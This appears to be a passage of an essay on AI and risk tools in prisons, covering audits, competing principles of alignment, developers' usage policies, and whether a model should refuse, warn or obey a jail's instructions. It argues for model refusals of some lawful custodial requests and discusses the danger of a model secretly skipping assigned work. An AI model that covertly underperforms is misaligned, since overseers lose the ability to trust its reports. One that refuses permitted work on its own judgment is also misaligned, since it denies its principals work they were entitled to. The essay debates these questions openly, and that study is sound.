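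Correct code can still make poor predictions, so the auditor should compare recent local scores with what people went on to do, and report false alarms and misses for each group. The Dutch service uses two tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, that nobody appears to have validated on Dutch offenders. The auditor should also check what the labels mean. A "high" rating on STATIC-99R, which the Dutch service also uses, starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while a "high" general rating on OxRec starts at 50%. Officers who use STATIC-99R see the points and the label but not the percentage, so they could easily think the two ratings mean the same thing.

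Call monitoring needs a different test because listening to a random sample of flagged calls reveals the share of false alarms, but not the threats that the software missed. If only one call in 10,000 contains a threat, a sample of 1,000 unflagged calls will probably contain none. The auditor could instead run staged recordings of threats through the software and count how many it flags. The recordings should include the languages and poor line quality found in the jail's real calls.

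The audit also has to cover how officers use the results. Officers' final judgements matched the results of the three Dutch tools for sexual offences in 82.1% of cases, but the inspectorate could not tell how often the tools had changed an officer's mind. An auditor could find out by having officers record their own rating before they see the score, and counting how often they change it and in which direction.

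Custodians can make challenges and inspections much easier by writing access to the code and data into the contract while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract should also let the auditor publish the results, including unfavourable ones.

When an audit finds an error, somebody has to trace the people it affected. The Dutch inspectorate recommended better testing and a progress report every six months, but not tracing the people with wrong scores. A custodian that keeps old inputs and outputs can recalculate each score, tell the people whose category changes and offer them a new decision. The man with someone else's robbery in his file needs a new parole hearing as well as a corrected score, because the board has already refused him.

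## Whose interests these systems should serve

An audit can show whether software calculates a parole score correctly, but not whether a parole board should have to obey it. People who agree about every error rate can still disagree about whom a system should serve. There are five main answers, and three cases help distinguish them. The state's aims conflict with the prisoner's in Louisiana's automatic parole bar, call flagging sometimes serves both, and their aims usually coincide in suicide detection.

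*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also takes account of the system's effects on everyone else. A call monitor that finds everything a sheriff is looking for is directly aligned. If it also stores a woman's voice because her brother phoned her from jail, it imposes what economists call an externality, a harm to an outsider. Korinek and Balwit argue that more robust engineering addresses direct alignment, while resolving conflicts between one party's goals and those of a wider group requires governance.

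Even direct alignment can mean several things. *Artificial intelligence, values and alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that follows instructions from AI that serves intentions, preferences, interests or values. Louisiana's parole software follows the legislature's instruction. But if legislators intended to keep the most dangerous people in prison, it may not serve that intention, because it can score a man with a drug addiction as a higher risk than a man who has killed someone.

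Gabriel looks for fair principles for aligning AI that people with different beliefs could endorse. He does not think theorists must first discover the one true morality. He considers three ways to find such principles. People could start from human rights that most cultures accept, choose rules without knowing whom the rules will affect, or combine their views by a method such as voting.

### Follow the custodian's lawful instructions

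A prison service answers to a legislature and the courts. Voters can remove legislators who pass a parole law they dislike, but not a programmer who quietly softens it. OpenAI also defers to accountable governments that respect the rule of law in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which cover law enforcement too. When such governments face hard trade-offs between safety and privacy, the company writes, "those decisions belong to them", although it refuses to support some uses. The US Defense Department went further in 2026, when it demanded access to the AI company Anthropic's models for every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

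This answer permits the parole bar unless a court strikes it down, and call flagging wherever the law allows it. It still constrains custodians somewhat. ICE's New York office kept its detention practices after a judge ordered it to change them, so software that helped the office keep them would fail this test too. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) also look to law for guidance on how AI should behave.

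Custodians are least accountable to the people harmed by these systems' errors. Most American prisoners can't vote, and grievance rules keep many of their complaints out of federal court. Someone who favors leaving these decisions to custodians could reply that courts exist partly to protect people who can't win elections, and that a software company would be even less accountable. That is a good argument against letting engineers decide, but not against stricter legal limits on custodians.

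### Follow instructions within limits set by prisoners' rights

The United Nations' minimum standards for prisons, the Nelson Mandela Rules, start from the idea that losing one's liberty is the punishment. A prison should not add to the suffering except where separation from society or discipline justifiably requires it. The General Assembly adopted the current version in 2015, before today's language models existed, but several rules apply easily to AI:

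- Rule 9 lets prisoners see their own records, subject to redactions that national law allows.
- Rule 36 permits no more restriction than safety, security and good order require.
- Rules 56 and 57 protect complaints from censorship and the people who make them from retaliation.
- Rule 58 lets prisoners contact family and friends "under necessary supervision".
- Rule 61 protects conversations with lawyers from interception.

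On this view, the custodian still gives the instructions, but some instructions are off limits. A jail could search calls for plans to smuggle in a weapon. It could not listen to a man's calls with his lawyer, or identify people who have complained about the food so that it can punish them. Suicide detection supports the jail's existing duty under Rule 30 to have health staff look for suicide risk when people arrive.

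The parole bar is harder to judge. Rule 87 recommends a gradual return to society, which can include supervised release, but gives nobody a right to parole. A defender of prisoners' rights could therefore accept the bar as long as prisoners can see their records, or reject it under another right, such as the right not to have a punishment increased after the crime was committed.

Critics can fairly call the limits loose. The Mandela Rules are not binding, and a word like "necessary" leaves much to the custodian's judgment. American constitutional law also defers to prison officials. In *Turner v. Safley* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed prisons to restrict constitutional rights if the restriction is reasonably related to a legitimate prison interest. A sheriff can describe almost any search as a security measure.

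Even a vaguely worded right rules out some clear abuses, and a vendor can turn it into a precise requirement. For example, software can block access to recordings of calls to registered lawyers, and an inspector can test whether it does. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* recommends that AI companies' statements of values engage more explicitly with human rights principles, partly because those principles address abuses of power.

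### Treat everyone's claims fairly

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, object to aligning AI only with human intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both approaches give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to those parties. The aim of being helpful, for example, does not specify whether a call monitor should help the sheriff, the prisoner, his mother or a witness he might threaten. They propose aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process.

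Treating claims fairly is different from adding up what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that an AI system with several principals should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible. Suppose a million residents would each pay $1 for the reassurance of having eight prisoners barred from parole, and the prisoners would each pay $100,000 to be released a year earlier. Adding up these preferences favours barring parole, by $1,000,000 to $800,000. Someone who thinks in terms of claims would first ask whether mild reassurance entitles anyone to a year of another person's life. A woman whom one of the prisoners has threatened to kill has a far stronger claim than the million residents.

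When a custodian can't satisfy every claim, it could use a lottery. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that algorithms should sometimes include randomness. Suppose a parole board can hear 40 of 80 applicants, and 20 of them have claims twice as strong as the other 60. A weighted lottery could give the 20 an 80% chance of a hearing and the 60 a 40% chance, which fills all 40 places on average. A board that always took the highest scores would hear all 20 and only 20 of the others, and might turn down the same 40 people every year.

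Gabriel's idea of choosing rules without knowing whom they will affect is also an argument against the bar. Someone who might turn out to be the prisoner, his next victim or a taxpayer would probably want to keep dangerous people in prison, but would also want to allow a hearing, which is a small burden compared with years of needless imprisonment. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel adds that fair outcomes require particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off.

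Every cut-off implies a weighting of needless detention against new crimes, even if nobody has written it down. People disagree about what that weighting should be. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer will give different answers, and people whom a released prisoner may hurt in future can't yet speak for themselves. A vendor that claims to have balanced everyone's interests may only have hidden its own preferences in the settings. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest impartial deliberation as a way to find principles. For a parole score, that could mean publishing the weighting and the reasons for it, so that others can dispute them.

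### Let people in custody help set the terms

JustLeadershipUSA, a group led by formerly incarcerated people, argues that those closest to the problem are closest to the solution. For example, a prisoner could have told the designers of a call-monitoring system that men borrow one another's PINs when they run out of money.

People who have been in custody may also dispute how custodians describe a system. James Kilgore spent six and a half years in prison and then wore an ankle monitor for a year. In *Understanding E-Carceration* (2022), he argues that electronic monitoring extends incarceration and is not an alternative to it. Eddie Ellis, who spent more than two decades in New York prisons, wrote an open letter asking people to stop using words such as "inmate" and "offender", because they turn people into things. A design team that included either man would probably have debated what to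 measure and what to call the results before debating accuracy.

AI companies have not given people in custody this role. The writer Doug Belshaw criticises Anthropic for choosing the values of its Claude models without giving affected communities any power to decide. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it collects public comments on its rules for how models should behave, but most people in prison lack the internet access to send one.

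Honest participation is difficult in custody. Prisoner representatives may fear retaliation or hope for favours, and a warden can pick representatives who will agree with him. Prisoners who smuggle drugs will want weak monitoring. Victims also have an interest in how these systems are used. American prisons can also prevent prisoners from organising. In *Jones v. North Carolina Prisoners' Labor Union* (1977), the Supreme Court let North Carolina ban the union's meetings and recruitment.

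Prisoners could help set the terms for these systems without having a veto, and former prisoners can speak more freely than current ones. Custodians consult guards even though guards have interests too. In Britain, User Voice, a charity founded by a former prisoner, has run elected prisoner councils, so representation is at least workable. Prisoners on such a council would probably reject the parole bar and seek limits on what staff may search for in calls. They might accept suicide detection if an alarm brought a nurse instead of a transfer to a bare cell.

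### Use nothing that people cannot contest

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems were making decisions about individuals without proper notice or a chance to be heard. A stricter version of her argument is that a custodian should not use a system at all if people can't contest its results. Custodians can't foresee every error, and the errors they miss will persist if the people affected can't report them. The Council of Europe recommends human review, which is a milder demand.

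A complete right to contest a score must let a prisoner correct typing errors and also show how he differs from the people in the data. Alonzo Allen had the chance to show this at his parole hearing in Louisiana. The automatic bar removes that chance, so prisoners subject to it have no complete right to contest the score, however accurate it is.

The rule can work in emergencies and investigations if it applies to consequences. A nurse can't wait for a hearing before she opens a cell door, and a man who learns that staff have flagged his calls may warn his accomplices. Staff could therefore check on a prisoner immediately, but he could challenge being kept under observation for a week. Investigators could listen in secret for a limited time, but could not discipline him without playing him the call. The rule works less well for a flag that stays in an intelligence file and leads to no formal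 decision, because the prisoner may never find out about it. A custodian would need to delete such flags after a fixed period or let an inspector review them.

### Where the answers agree and where they part

| Answer | Automatic parole bar | Call flagging | Suicide detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful instructions | Yes, unless a court strikes it down | Yes, where the law allows it | Yes |
| Limits set by rights | Depends on which rights apply to parole | Only as far as security requires | Yes, with medical privacy |
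| Fair treatment of claims | No, without an individual hearing | Yes, for serious threats | Yes, if help follows |
| Terms prisoners help to set | Probably not | On agreed terms | Probably, with an agreed response |
| Contestable results only | No | Yes, if people can answer a flag before punishment | Yes, with a challenge afterwards |

The swapped formulas in the Dutch risk tool were wrong under all five views, because those errors served nobody. All five also rule out using software to search confidential calls to lawyers, at least where the law protects those calls. A custodian can fix such problems without deciding which view is right.

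These answers lead to different judgments about the flagged call in Suffolk County, in which a man told his father that the jail was hiding a COVID-19 outbreak. Someone who supports following any lawful instruction would only ask whether the jail had the authority to search the call and whether it punished him illegally. A prisoners' representative would not have agreed to the search. Someone who weighs competing claims would add that other prisoners and their families had a strong interest in hearing about an outbreak.

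A person can hold more than one of these views. A legislature could accept that custodians should give the instructions, set limits based on the Mandela Rules, and require an appeal.

### What better accuracy can settle

More accurate predictions can end some disagreements about values. Suppose 100 prisoners each have a 40% chance of reoffending. One official thinks a new crime is nine times as bad as needless detention, so she would hold anyone with more than a 10% chance. Her colleague thinks the two are equally bad and would hold only people with more than a 50% chance, so they disagree about all 100. If they could predict exactly who would reoffend, both would hold those prisoners and release the rest.

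Now suppose a better tool shows that 40 of the 100 have a 95% chance of reoffending and the other 60 have about a 3% chance. Both officials would hold the same 40 and release the same 60, even though they still disagree about how bad each error is. Their different cut-offs matter only for people whose risk falls between 10% and 50%, and nobody is in that range under the new tool. No existing score separates people nearly this well.

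A third official who thinks every prisoner must be able to earn release would still object to holding the 40 without a hearing. She objects to the rule, and her objection does not depend on the prediction.

More accurate call flagging would also satisfy some critics but not others. In the earlier example of a million calls, only 90 of the detector's 10,089 flags were right. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent call in 100,000, staff would get about 100 flags, and 90% would be right. They would listen to about 10 innocent conversations instead of 9,999. That should make people worried about false accusations much happier, but those who object to software transcribing a million private calls would gain nothing, and prisoners whose jail is searching for complaints would be worse off.

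Most disagreements about suicide detection are about facts that a field trial could settle, such as whether alarms bring help sooner and how many are false. But a trial could not settle whether a competent adult may refuse a monitoring wristband, because that depends on how much weight his choice deserves when his life may be at risk.

### What AI developers permit

The companies that make general-purpose AI models have published policies on whose interests their models should serve. These policies matter when a vendor uses a model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT inside its product, perhaps to search call transcripts or summarise a prisoner's file. They have little bearing on risk scores such as PATTERN and OxRec, which are separate statistical formulas.

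Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, bars customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, including decisions to investigate, detain, sentence, and grant or revoke early release. The ban on suggesting decisions is important because custodians often defend a tool by saying it only makes recommendations. An earlier Anthropic policy mentioned only parole eligibility and sentencing under criminal justice decisions. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, and the changes are based partly on surveillance misuse the company had observed.

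The policy also forbids tracking people's communications or associations without their consent, including by analysing old recordings. That appears to rule out most call monitoring, but the policy doesn't define consent, and a vendor could argue that callers consent when they stay on the line after a warning. Its examples of acceptable tracking include fraud checks on a bank account and apps that people have opted into, and people can generally leave both. A flag that suggests an investigation may be prohibited even if the callers consented.

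OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, require the company's approval for any law enforcement use. They also prohibit using profiling or personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and automating high-stakes decisions in law enforcement or migration without human review.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending for or against parole | Prohibited | Needs approval, and a person must exercise real judgement |
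| Monitoring calls without consent | Prohibited | Needs approval, and may not amount to mass domestic surveillance |
| Inferring emotions to prevent suicide | The ban on inferring emotions exempts medical and safety uses | The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools |
| Exceptions for public bodies | Contracts tailored to the customer's mission and legal powers | Case-by-case approval |

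Anthropic's safety exemption could be broad. A vendor that claims to spot an imminent attack from a prisoner's face would say it was acting for safety, however weak the science.

OpenAI's principles for government work add a requirement that human review be meaningful in practice. The company warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess it. A jail worker with 10,089 flagged calls and no time to listen to them would not meet that standard. The principles also prohibit AI that automatically triggers a decision about someone's liberty, so OpenAI could not supply a model to run a rule like Louisiana's. They prohibit domestic monitoring used to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, which would cover a search meant to punish prisoners who complain.

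Other developers have similar rules. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI barred tracking people without their consent and required human supervision of automated decisions in areas that affect people's rights. A vendor can avoid much of this oversight by running an open-weight model, one whose files are public, on its own servers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in these policies to publish its exceptions for governments. A prisoner might read that Anthropic bans using its AI for parole recommendations and not know that his state has a contract allowing it. Anthropic requires customers to tell people when AI contributed to certain high-risk decisions, including decisions about immigration status. This requirement doesn't cover criminal justice decisions, because the policy bans using AI for them. If a contract lifted the ban, the prisoner would be told only if the contract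 or the law required it.

### Duties to people who are not users

Besides setting rules for customers, developers describe how the model itself should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should consider. The first group, called principals, consists of Anthropic, the business that deploys the model and the person using it. Everyone else belongs only to the second group.

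A prisoner who talked to Claude in a jail's chatbot booth would be a user, and the jail could not instruct Claude to deceive him in ways that harm him or endanger his health. If the jail instead used Claude to read his call transcripts, he would be a third party. Claude should still consider his wellbeing, but it would be working for the jail, so the prisoners with the most at stake would have the weaker protection.

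Askell and colleagues compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes that protect others. The comparison works best where a code exists, such as the law protecting confidential calls to a lawyer. There may be no code for a score that a prisoner can't improve, and the model would then have to weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority against privacy, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable people. The document lists all of these as values to consider but gives no formula for ranking them.

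OpenAI gives its models less room to judge. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. OpenAI explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The *Model Spec* also lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate.

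Both documents describe intentions, and trained models do not always match them. Anthropic also has specialised models that its constitution does not fully cover. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's document recognises no rights for users and gives no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. A prisoner who is not a user has even less to appeal to.

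### Refuse, warn or obey

Suppose a jail lawfully instructs a model to flag every call in which a prisoner mentions a reporter. The model can refuse, comply with a warning, or comply without one. Developers can influence which it does. Many train their models to refuse requests that break their usage policies, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes.

A model usually can't check why the jail wants the calls. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. If 1,000 jails asked for calls that mention reporters, a few might be protecting a witness whose name had leaked, but many would be looking for critics. The better policy seems to be to refuse and invite the jail to describe the specific threat. If the jails instead asked for calls that mention suicide so that a nurse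 could visit, nearly all the requests would help the caller, and refusing could lead to a death.

A warning is appropriate when an instruction is reasonable but likely to produce errors. The model could add a note that *mara* has two meanings, or that its transcript of a sentence is uncertain. But a warning helps only if it reaches someone willing to act on it. Staff will soon ignore the same note on 10,000 flags, and a jail that is searching for critics is unlikely to act on a warning that the search harms them. Warnings would protect prisoners better if the system also saved them in a log that an inspector or a defence lawyer could read.

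A model that refuses should do so openly. If it secretly skipped calls about reporters, staff would believe they had searched everything, and secret skipping could also hide a missed suicide threat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage saying that Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector" that can keep its reasons private but must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best.

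The question of whether a system should refuse hardly applies to the automatic parole bar, because software that adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off cannot refuse. A general-purpose model could refuse to write or run the code, but the state could hire a programmer to do it in an afternoon.

### Staff who object and companies that overrule

Custodial authorities have always depended on people to carry out their orders. A guard told to listen to a prisoner's call with his lawyer can refuse, or report the order to an inspector. Askell and colleagues argue that the need for many people's cooperation has historically been a check on illegitimate power, and that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They want Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with illegitimate uses of power. Suppose a jail needs ten officers for an abusive search,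 and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is about 40%, but it falls to zero if software that carries out any order replaces all ten.

This argument can overstate how willing prison staff are to object to harsh orders. Some Louisiana parole board members treated the score as a bar to parole before the law made it one, and ICE's New York office detained nearly everyone. Staff also object to rules they think are too lenient. But a possible check on an order is lost if no one in a position to object ever sees it.

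A guard's refusal affects one jail, and a colleague may disagree with it, while a refusal built into a model applies to every customer at once. If the vendor serves 250 facilities, a mistaken refusal could stop a legitimate search in all of them.

Much of this section's first answer also applies here, because a company that designs its model to refuse may be overriding elected officials. OpenAI writes that democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in March 2026 that they "don't get to weigh in on" particular military strikes, whatever they thought of them, according to Techdirt. In 2025, American law enforcement agencies complained that Anthropic's restrictions hampered them, Gizmodo reported.

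When a company declines to supply a service, the government can still pass a law, hire staff or find another supplier, so the refusal doesn't quite overrule it. Refusal comes closer to a veto when only a few companies sell capable models. Governments also have power over the companies. When Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control, the government labelled the company a security risk. A federal judge called this retaliation, according to Open Magazine. The ruling is a victory for Anthropic, but prisoners can't rely on every vendor to refuse.

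SiliconANGLE (2025) observes that AI companies are making policy choices that lawmakers have not made. Legislatures could make those choices themselves. A law that prohibits searches for complaints and requires a hearing before a score can block parole would bind every vendor and give prisoners rights they could enforce. A model could then refuse an order to break that law without overruling anyone.
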